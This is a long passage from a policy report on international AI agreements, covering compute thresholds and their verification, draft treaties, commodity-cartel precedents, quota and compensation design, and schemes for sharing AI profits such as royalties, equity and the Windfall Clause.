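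An agreement's purpose determines how much cheating it can survive. A price agreement only has to hold down the total supply, so if a coffee exporter ships 10 per cent more than its share, the price slips and the other members complain. A safety limit has to bind even the most reckless developer in the world. If a government secretly trains a system that gives it a decisive military advantage, the others may have no way to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cooperation between states often rests on the threat of retaliation, which is useless if a single violation can make retaliation impossible.

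### What inspectors could count

| Limit on | What inspectors would count | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP in each training run, or in each country per year | More efficient training methods |
| Chips | Chips made, sold or installed | Hidden stocks; factories outside the agreement |
| Deployment | Chips running a model, or its users | Copies of the weights on undeclared machines |
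| Capabilities | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Abilities that the tests miss |

Training compute is the most popular measure, but there is little agreement on the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes treaty proposals with thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Domestic rules have tended to set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

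A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Tests on the finished model are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's prompts can change the results significantly, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not claim its tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. A compute threshold therefore works best as a way to select which models inspectors should examine.

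### A limit that exempts the body

William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would mainly divide the market. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the body's approval and under oversight to check that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. Non-members would have to respect the same threshold to stay in good standing. A run of that size would take about four months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their maximum low-precision speed.

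The limit would not hold back the body itself. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI forward and thinks the extra control would be worth it. A government that wants less frontier development would get more of it under this limit, at least at first.

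The body could change the threshold as AI improved. However, the draft doesn't list changing the threshold or approving individual training runs as major decisions. Both would apparently need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. It could let American companies train above the threshold and refuse everyone else. Enforcement, by contrast, needs a two-thirds majority, so the United States might need other members' votes to punish a violator.

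### A limit that binds everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose rules that would bind every party, including the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that sees superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their November draft would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. It does not create a development body, but a globally monitored AI project is one of the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions.

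| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; listed methods only |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
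| Making AI chips | Tracked from the factory; annual output may be capped |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those developers have already completed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models. The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

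Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed as in the earlier example, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster would find it very hard to break the ban. Governments would have to move all larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require connections between chips to be slow enough that, with 2025 methods, a data centre could run a model but not train one.

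The ban's weak point is that a state could break it with a hidden cluster that its rivals might not find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the ban by reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 could do it in four months.

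The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection would need consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The two governments' own intelligence operations and the draft's protections for whistleblowers would partly make up for this veto.

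States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips from its members. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Its judgement that running existing models poses little danger dates from August 2025, and models have improved since.

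### How a fixed threshold ages

Both drafts set their thresholds in FLOP, so the limits would loosen as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later. A developer could then train the equivalent model without the body's approval under MacAskill's treaty, and without the check on whether it could automate AI research.

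| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² |

Nobody knows which row is right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Using one rough method, they found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a median of about tenfold a year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they consider the method unreliable.

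Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much slower progress in small training runs than implied by an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed individual features of a small language model and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together with innovations from other studies, these changes explained a gain of less than 100-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

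They attribute most of the rest to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, it needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If this pattern holds, a rule that keeps all training runs small might stay effective for longer than progress at the frontier suggests. But their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their conclusions about large training runs are extrapolations.

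The difference matters most for the limit on unmonitored chips. If efficiency triples every year, 16 H100s can do after three years what would have taken 432 at the start. To keep the same protection, inspectors would by then have to monitor anything larger than about half of one H100. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, they could still leave clusters of four unmonitored.

This is why the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work, while leaving research on specific applications unrestricted. The drafters dislike this restriction but think a limit on computation would fail without it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A new method that needed only a few researchers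 and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

Treaty writers could also keep revising the threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have governments meet at least once a year, while another would have the threshold reviewed every couple of months. Under the November 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could restore the old threshold by withholding approval.

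It would be safer to reverse the default, so that the threshold fell, perhaps threefold every year, unless both governments agreed to stop it. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If it fell only 1.5-fold, the threshold would be eight times too low, and the rule would catch many harmless models. Regular tests of models trained just below the threshold would help show which error was occurring.

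Negotiators also need to agree on what the threshold is for. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold meant to single out the leading models would have to rise. One meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger would have to fall.

### Tin, coffee and oil

From 1956 the International Tin Council, an organisation of producing and consuming countries, tried to keep the price of tin within an agreed range. When the price was low, its manager bought tin for a buffer stock and the producers limited their exports. By the early 1980s demand was weak, partly because aluminium had replaced tinplate in many drinks cans. Brazil, which was not a member, roughly tripled its output between 1981 and 1985. The council kept buying tin with borrowed money until it ran out of funds on 24 October 1985, owing banks and metal dealers about £900 million. The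 price of tin then roughly halved, and the London Metal Exchange did not trade it again until 1989. That year Britain's highest court ruled that the member states did not have to pay the council's debts.

The coffee agreement of 1962 was better enforced, because importing members, including the United States, checked that shipments were within the exporters' quotas. But exporters sold their surplus to countries outside the agreement, often at much lower prices. The quotas also depended heavily on past sales, so they adjusted poorly when buyers wanted more of the milder coffees from Central America. Brazil would not accept a smaller share, and the members suspended the quotas on 4 July 1989. The average price fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to about 72 cents in 1990.

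The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas since 1982, and its members have usually exceeded them. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that members' combined output was above their combined quotas 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia supported the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in mid-1985. It then abandoned the cuts, and by mid-1986 the price of oil had fallen by more than half. High prices had also encouraged production outside OPEC, notably in the North Sea and Mexico.

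### Which of these failures could recur in AI

Substitutes are the most serious problem for a production limit on AI. Aluminium took decades to replace tin in cans, but a better training method can spread as soon as someone publishes it. Developers might also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when answering questions, which a limit on training would not cover.

Producers outside the agreement may be easier to contain than they were in tin. Brazil, which was outside the tin agreement, had its own ore, but a state that wants to train a frontier model needs advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chip exporters could therefore enforce an AI limit much as coffee importers enforced the coffee quotas. This protection will weaken as China's chip industry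 grows.

Cheating would be rarer than in OPEC if governments believed that breaking the limit endangered them too. An oil producer that exceeds its quota gains revenue at its partners' expense and has no reason to fear the extra oil. But a government that doubts the danger of advanced AI would see a limit as a chance to overtake rivals that comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that major powers accepted the ban on biological weapons partly because nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and that the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once those defences began to look workable. Under a safety limit on AI, major powers would have to keep their promise even as the technology became more useful.

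Running out of money is the least likely of these failures, because an AI agreement would not require anyone to buy surplus models to support their price. The agreement could still fail this way if it relied on compensation that members later stopped paying.

### Dividing a quota

A threshold for each training run doesn't limit the total, since a country could train any number of models just below it. Governments could instead agree on an annual total and divide it. If they divided it by past production, the shares would favor whoever started first and could become outdated, as happened with coffee. Quotas based on capacity can encourage countries to inflate it. When OPEC considered linking quotas to oil reserves in the 1980s, several members sharply raised their reported reserves without matching discoveries. Similarly, if AI quotas depended on the number of chips installed, governments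 would have a reason to buy more before the count.

Equal shares would be fairer but could waste most of the allowance. If a treaty permitted 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year and divided it equally among 100 states, each would receive 10²⁵, enough for a model far behind the frontier. A tonne of coffee is worth about as much in a small shipment as in a large one, but computation is worth more when a developer can use it all in one run. Poorer states would probably sell their shares, and a few large developers would end up with most of the total. For most countries, guaranteed time on the body's computers would be more useful than a licence to train a weak model.

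### Paying states to stop

States that give up a national project have a good claim to compensation. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that countries denied a technology under an agreement will undermine the agreement unless they receive enough in return. Firms that want to sell to those countries will also press for weaker rules. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western controls on exports to communist countries.

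It is hard to measure what a state has given up. If the body paid for abandoned plans, governments would announce projects just to cancel them. Payment should depend on things inspectors can verify, such as chips a state moves into monitored facilities or a training programme it closes. Private owners would also have a claim, although under the November 2025 draft they could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Researchers would need new jobs. An international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere.

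MacAskill's treaty would reserve 10 per cent of the body's equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally and half split by population. If 190 countries shared it, China and India would each receive about 0.9 per cent of the body's equity. That could be a generous offer to India, which has no leading developer to restrain, but China would be giving up one of the world's two leading AI industries for almost the same share. Compensation for forgone development would therefore have to be separate from a general share of the benefits, and money alone might not satisfy China.

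### The dispute over a single developer

If nobody else may train frontier models, the body has a monopoly. Forethought lists the main objections as less innovation, more bureaucracy and a greater risk that someone abuses the concentrated power. If the body were slow or incompetent, it could also fall behind a rival or lose control of its own system. With only one developer, researchers would have fewer independent designs to compare, and a flaw in its model could affect every country that used it.

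Supporters reply that a monopoly would have time to be careful. MacAskill thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and that the body could develop safer uses of AI first. To keep some competition, the body could hire several companies and leave smaller models to the market. But if it gave each new contract to the company with the strongest model, it would recreate the race it was supposed to end. It would need to reward contractors for reliability and for finding faults in one another's work instead.

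The argument about power depends on what would happen without the body. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might end up in charge of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think economies of scale might produce a monopoly anyway, in which case an accountable monopoly would be better. They also warn that limits without a joint developer could keep rivals close together, making the race more dangerous.

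A natural monopoly did not seem close in late 2025. In the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, the ten best models came from several companies and scored within about 0.2 points of each other. The frontier advanced 0.55 points a year on that scale, so the companies were probably only months apart. On that evidence, a treaty monopoly would remove competition that exists and might last.

A limit on the body itself would answer part of the objection. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ FLOP, and it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Members would still have to trust one institution with the strongest models, but the laboratory could not use its monopoly to build ever larger ones. The United States would probably resist such a ceiling if it expected to control the body, and its partners would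 have the most reason to insist on one.

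## How should the revenue be shared?

Money is the most flexible benefit the body could offer. Dennis and colleagues point out that a government can spend cash on computing, on access to models or on something unrelated to AI. An agreement to share money must specify the percentage to be paid, what it is a percentage of, who receives the money and who can change these terms. The body could pay out a percentage of its revenue (a royalty) or of its profit. It could also give or sell equity (ownership) to governments and investors, who would then receive dividends.

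### Royalty, profit share or equity

Suppose the body earns $200 billion in a year from selling access to its models and spends $150 billion on chips, electricity and staff. A 5 per cent royalty on revenue would pay $10 billion, while a 10 per cent share of the profit would pay only $5 billion. If costs were $220 billion instead, the body would make a loss and only the royalty would pay anything.

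| Billions of dollars | Ordinary year | Loss-making year | Boom year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Costs | 150 | 220 | 150 |
| **5% royalty** | **10** | **10** | **20** |
| **10% profit share** | **5** | **0** | **25** |
| **10% equity, if the body pays out half its profit** | **2.5** | **0** | **12.5** |

At these rates, the profit share pays more than the royalty only when profit is more than half of revenue. A poor state that needs a steady income would probably prefer the royalty. The body's investors would probably prefer the profit share, because the royalty takes a fifth of their profit in the ordinary year and raises their loss from $20 billion to $30 billion in the bad year. The body might also raise its prices to cover a royalty, and states that bought access would then pay for part of their own benefit.

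Equity gives its owner a claim on current and future profits, and often a vote. But it pays no income while the body reinvests its profits. In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A body that funded even larger runs, as he wants, might not pay a dividend for years.

### How a profit can disappear

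Profit depends partly on how accountants measure costs. Suppose the body hires a company to develop and sell its models, and the company owes other states 10 per cent of its profit from this work. The company rents its computers from a cloud business in the same corporate group. In an ordinary year, the company makes a profit of $50 billion and owes $5 billion. If the cloud business raises the rent by $40 billion, the company's profit falls to $10 billion and it owes $1 billion. The group earns as much as before, because the extra rent goes to the cloud business.

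A transfer price is the price that one part of a group charges another. Tax authorities generally require it to match what unrelated companies would have agreed on. That works well for goods with an open market, such as copper. Few companies rent out clusters large enough to train a frontier model, so an auditor would have little to compare the rent with.

Honest accountants can calculate different profits for the same developer. If the developer buys chips for $120 billion and expects them to last six years, it counts $20 billion a year as a cost. If it expects them to last three years, it counts $40 billion a year, and the profit share is $2 billion a year lower for the first three years. Higher payments in later years make up the difference, but only if the agreement is still in force.

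A royalty on revenue is harder to avoid than a share of profit because it doesn't depend on costs. Still, a developer could reduce it by selling access cheaply to a sister company that resells it at full price, or by bundling the model with office software and attributing most of the revenue to the software. A developer that used its own model, for example to trade shares or design drugs, might report no revenue from it. The agreement would need to value such use at the price an outside customer would pay.

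### Dividing $50 billion under MacAskill's draft

MacAskill's draft treaty distributes money through equity. If the body paid out its whole $50 billion profit, the United States would receive $26 billion for its 52 per cent, the other eight founders $7.5 billion between them, and the buyers of the 23 per cent on sale $11.5 billion. All of these shareholders would have paid for their shares. The remaining $5 billion would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half in proportion to population. With 190 such countries, the equal half would give each about $13 million, and the other half would come to about $0.30 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

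| | Population | Equal share | Population share | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | $13.2 million | $443 million | $456 million | $0.31 |
| Ethiopia | 135 million | $13.2 million | $40.7 million | $53.8 million | $0.40 |
| Switzerland | 9 million | $13.2 million | $2.7 million | $15.9 million | $1.76 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $13.2 million | $3,000 | $13.2 million | $1,316 |

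This amount would be about a fifth of Tuvalu's GDP but negligible for India. Dividing the whole $5 billion by population would cut Tuvalu's payment to about $6,000 and raise India's to $885 million. The draft also does not account for need, so Switzerland would get more than four times as much per person as Ethiopia. The formulas under discussion at the Seabed Authority, by contrast, favour poorer states.

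It is unclear who within a country should receive the money. Dennis and colleagues note that paying governments raises concerns about transparency and political interference, while paying individuals directly means outsiders decide how to allocate resources in another country. If each person received 30 or 40 cents, sending the payments would probably cost more than the payments are worth.

The draft's promises to non-members are also loosely worded. One passage reserves equity for them, but another offers only "a fraction of the profits", which might not include a claim on the body's assets if the body were sold. The draft promises them "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining either the share or the resources.

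A larger problem is that the draft's list of major decisions omits prices and dividends, so the United States could apparently set both alone. If it had the body cut all its prices by a quarter and sales volumes stayed the same, the $50 billion profit would disappear. If American customers made 60 per cent of the purchases, they would save $30 billion, which is more than the $26 billion their government would lose in dividends. Countries in good standing would lose their $5 billion and save only on what they bought. A government could make this choice just because cheap AI is popular with voters. To protect non-members, the treaty could make their share a royalty, or require a larger majority for decisions on prices and dividends.

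### The Windfall Clause

A percentage that suits a modest profit may look too low if AI becomes enormously profitable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The rate would rise with the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

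| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those in the seabed profit shares, so a company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. The body in the earlier example would owe nothing, because world output is already well over $100 trillion a year, which makes the lowest band wide enough to cover the body's whole $50 billion.

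O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might agree to this because the promise costs little when they make it. They assume that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of ever making such a profit, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting these distant payments at roughly 10 per cent a year, they value the promise at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. This value is sensitive to the discount rate, and would be about $1 billion at exactly 10 per cent.

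The low expected cost also supports the paper's legal argument. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. The paper compares the clause to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been an absurd amount to pay him in 2005 if anyone had known they would be worth that much.

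Both arguments weaken as AI companies grow. If a developer thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of a windfall, the promise costs ten times as much, and even more if the windfall is likely to come before 2060. A company can accept the clause most easily when it has little idea whether the clause will ever apply.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies might avoid the clause through contractual loopholes and "strategic accounting practices", though they think careful drafting could prevent some of this. The rising rates create one loophole. If the company in their example split into two, each making $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20 per cent band, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The clause would therefore have to treat companies with the same owners as one.

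OpenAI came closest to adopting such a rule. It originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit that controlled it. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues reported that it planned to drop this model to attract investors, and a restructuring that October ended the cap. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. Anthropic's legal form allows it to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests but does not require it to give profits away.

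Governments could achieve the same result through tax, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better overall. But a tax needs a political majority, and most of the money would probably stay in the country that collected it. A treaty body could write the rising schedule into its founding agreement rather than depend on voluntary promises. Its members would have the same reason as companies to agree early, before they knew how large the profits would be.

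### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to share the profits without creating an intergovernmental developer. People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies developing AGI. There could be one such company or several, each regulated by the government of its home country. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. Investors from any one country might be limited to a combined stake of, say, 20 per cent. Foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, though a few people hold controlling stakes in both.

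Bostrom's main concern is expropriation. A company that made vast profits while automating away many jobs would tempt its own government to nationalise it or impose a special tax. He argues that wide ownership would make this less likely, because influential people at home and abroad would lose money if it happened. Multinational companies investing in countries with weak legal systems similarly bring in prominent local families as partners. He also expects company and property law, which courts have applied for generations, to be more dependable than a new treaty. For further protection, he suggests dispersed data centres and shared kill switches, much as MacAskill does.

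This argument is more reassuring for American investors than for foreign ones. The US government could seize foreign-owned shares without taking any from influential Americans. Governments also set property rights aside in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Chinese investors in an American AI company could expect similar treatment in a conflict over Taiwan. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to force foreigners to sell, but he accepts that China might continue its own AGI projects even if it owned shares and trusted that promise.

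The other major objection is that poor states cannot afford many shares. Suppose the company makes $50 billion a year in profit, pays it all out as dividends, and has a market value of $1 trillion. Ethiopia would have to spend about $1.1 billion on shares to receive the $54 million a year that it would get for free under MacAskill's draft.

Bostrom acknowledges this inequity but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. Americans make up only 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned by the US government would exclude nearly everyone. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. This is a reasonable case against a purely national project, but it doesn't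 show that selling shares would be fairer than an international body that reserved some equity for everyone.

Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which a public institution buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. The institution's income would tend to rise with AI profits, so it would have the most to distribute when AI was disrupting economies most. But someone would first have to pay for the shares, which would cost more once investors expected large profits.

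The host country would also collect tax before shareholders received anything. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, the American government would take up to $10.5 billion of a $50 billion profit, even if it owned no shares. Bostrom gives this as one reason other countries might prefer a body modelled on Intelsat, where they would have a better chance of negotiating tax relief.

### What benefit-sharing funds have collected

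Several international funds already collect money for sharing the benefits of genetic resources or protecting nature. Their results vary enormously.

| Fund | Who pays, and how much | Money so far |
|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza framework (2011) | Manufacturers; a fixed total of about $28 million a year | Well over $200 million in its first decade |
| Plant Treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund | Seed companies; usually 0.77% of sales of certain new varieties | First sizeable payment, in 2018, was $119,083 |
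| Cali Fund (2025) | Companies that use genetic data; 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, voluntarily | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Global Biodiversity Framework Fund (2023) | Governments; whatever they pledge | $446 million pledged |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement (2026) | Developed states; an annual contribution | Nothing due until members adopt a budget |

The influenza framework of the World Health Organization (WHO) grew out of a dispute with Indonesia, which in 2007 stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to WHO's laboratory network because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011. Manufacturers that use the network now pay half of its estimated running costs, divided among them by a formula, and WHO spends most of the money on preparing poorer countries for a pandemic. Large vaccine makers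 also sign contracts that reserve part of their production for WHO if a pandemic begins.

The Plant Treaty, in force since 2004, gives breeders access to a shared pool of seeds and other material from major crops. Breeders who develop a new variety from this pool owe a share of its sales only if they stop others from using it for research and breeding, usually with a patent. Developing a variety can take a decade, and many breeders avoid paying by leaving their varieties available or using other collections. The first sizeable payment came 14 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty's fund has spent more than $20 million on projects in developing countries, but most of that money came from voluntary government contributions.

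The Cali Fund covers digital sequence information, meaning the genetic codes of plants, animals and microbes that scientists publish in open databases. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies can use this information without visiting the country the organism came from. The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. According to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026), a British company called TierraViva AI paid in $1,000 in 2025, and the fund earned $7 in interest, paid $10 in fees and distributed nothing. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* reports that two more small companies had contributed by October 2026, when the total was $7,085.

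Large companies have little reason to pay into the Cali Fund when their competitors do not. The Straits Times quotes a policy adviser who knew of no country that had a law rewarding contributions, or was even discussing one. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they worry that national laws may charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation says that not every medicine depends on genetic data, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target*.

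The research group Zero Carbon Analytics calculated that the 15 largest drug companies would have paid $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News. Their combined profit was about $161 billion, and 1 per cent of that would be $1.6 billion, so the lower figure presumably reflects the revenue option. Paying 0.1 per cent of revenue is cheaper than paying 1 per cent of profit for any company whose profit is more than a tenth of its revenue, and companies that can choose between the two will probably choose the cheaper one.

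Governments have given far more than companies to another biodiversity fund. UA.News' *$60 million pledged to biodiversity fund at COP17* reports that the Global Biodiversity Framework Fund had allocated $362.1 million to 82 projects by late October 2026. Its contributors include 14 national governments, whose payments do not depend on product sales.

The high-seas biodiversity agreement, in force since 17 January 2026, covers genetic resources from waters beyond national jurisdiction. Each year, developed member states must contribute an amount equal to half of what they owe towards the treaty's general budget. Members can later add charges on commercial products. There is no evidence yet on how well this works, because members must first adopt a budget at a conference due by January 2027.

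### The unfinished pathogen annex

WHO's members are now negotiating a broader version of the influenza bargain. WHO says they adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting products to an annex. Under the planned system, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that WHO would distribute these according to risk and need, and that states cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

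Governments had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026. On 13 November, they renewed their commitment to complete it for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Some of the remaining disputes are basic. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the September talks ended without consensus on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Negotiators also disagreed about what a government must do when it detects one, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should sit on the advisory group.

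Governments settled the percentage before they agreed on what it would apply to. An AI agreement could stall in the same way if it promised states 10 per cent of profits but left the definition of profit to an annex.

### Fixed payments and shares of future sales

The figures only partly support choosing fixed contributions over shares of eventual sales. The influenza framework collects more in two days, on average, than the Plant Treaty received in its first sizeable payment from sales. A fixed sum is due every year whether or not a product succeeds, and nobody has to prove which sample or gene led to which product.

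The comparison is imperfect, though. The Cali Fund asks for a share of current profits, so companies can pay without waiting for a future product. Its failure mainly shows that companies will not pay voluntarily. WHO can insist on payment because manufacturers need new virus samples from its network, whereas anyone can download genetic sequences for free. Charges on sales can raise a lot of money when the collector controls the resource. For example, governments that own oilfields earn large royalties because they can refuse to let a company drill.

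An AI body that sold API access could cut off a customer or contractor that did not pay, much as the owner of an oilfield could. It would lose most of that leverage once it handed over the model weights, so a company receiving them should pay a substantial sum first.

Even a body that could collect its royalties might have little income to share at first. Suppose Tuvalu can choose between a fixed $10 million a year from the start and its share of profits, which is $13.2 million a year but begins in the sixth year. After ten years, the fixed payments would have brought in $100 million and the profit share $66 million. The totals would be about equal after 20 years. The fixed payment is the safer choice if the body might fail or the agreement might collapse, but the profit share would bring in far more if profits grew tenfold.

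The treaty could avoid this choice by giving each state the larger of the two amounts each year, as the 1982 seabed terms did with the annual fee and the production charge. The founders would have to finance the fixed payments until the body made a profit. Paying 190 countries $10 million each would cost $1.9 billion a year, just over 1 per cent of the $150 billion the body spends in the example's ordinary year.

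## Where do the precedents fail as guides to AI?

Most of the models for an AI body's terms come from the seabed treaty and Intelsat. AI differs from both minerals and satellites in ways that affect some terms much more than others.

| | Seabed minerals | Communications satellites | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner before the agreement | Nobody | Governments and a few companies | Companies and their shareholders |
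| What one user takes from another | Ore, which is gone once mined | Satellite capacity | Computing time, though anyone can copy the weights |
| Revenue when governments negotiate | A forecast | A forecast based on telephone traffic | About $27 billion a quarter at two companies |
| Cost of refusing the terms | Little so far | No vote and no return on capital | Possibly very large, or even negative for a leading state |
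| Who suffers if things go wrong | Rival exporters and marine life | Investors and customers | Possibly everyone |

### Who could claim a share of AI?

Governments could attach conditions to seabed mining because nobody owned the minerals. The legal scholar Christopher Mirasola, in *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, finds that the common heritage principle has little firm content beyond a ban on sovereign claims, some benefit for humanity and a requirement of peaceful use. Even these elements are disputed for resources that nobody owns. In a 2020 executive order, for example, the United States declined to treat outer space as a global commons (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, 2026).

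AI systems do have owners. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.8 trillion after their first day of trading in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). A government that wanted to share the income from AI would have to persuade, tax or expropriate those owners, so it would need a reason other than the absence of an owner.

One reason the precedents may fail is that the public wrote the training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. It assumes a writer who produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training,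 and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. The wage assumptions are very low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million.

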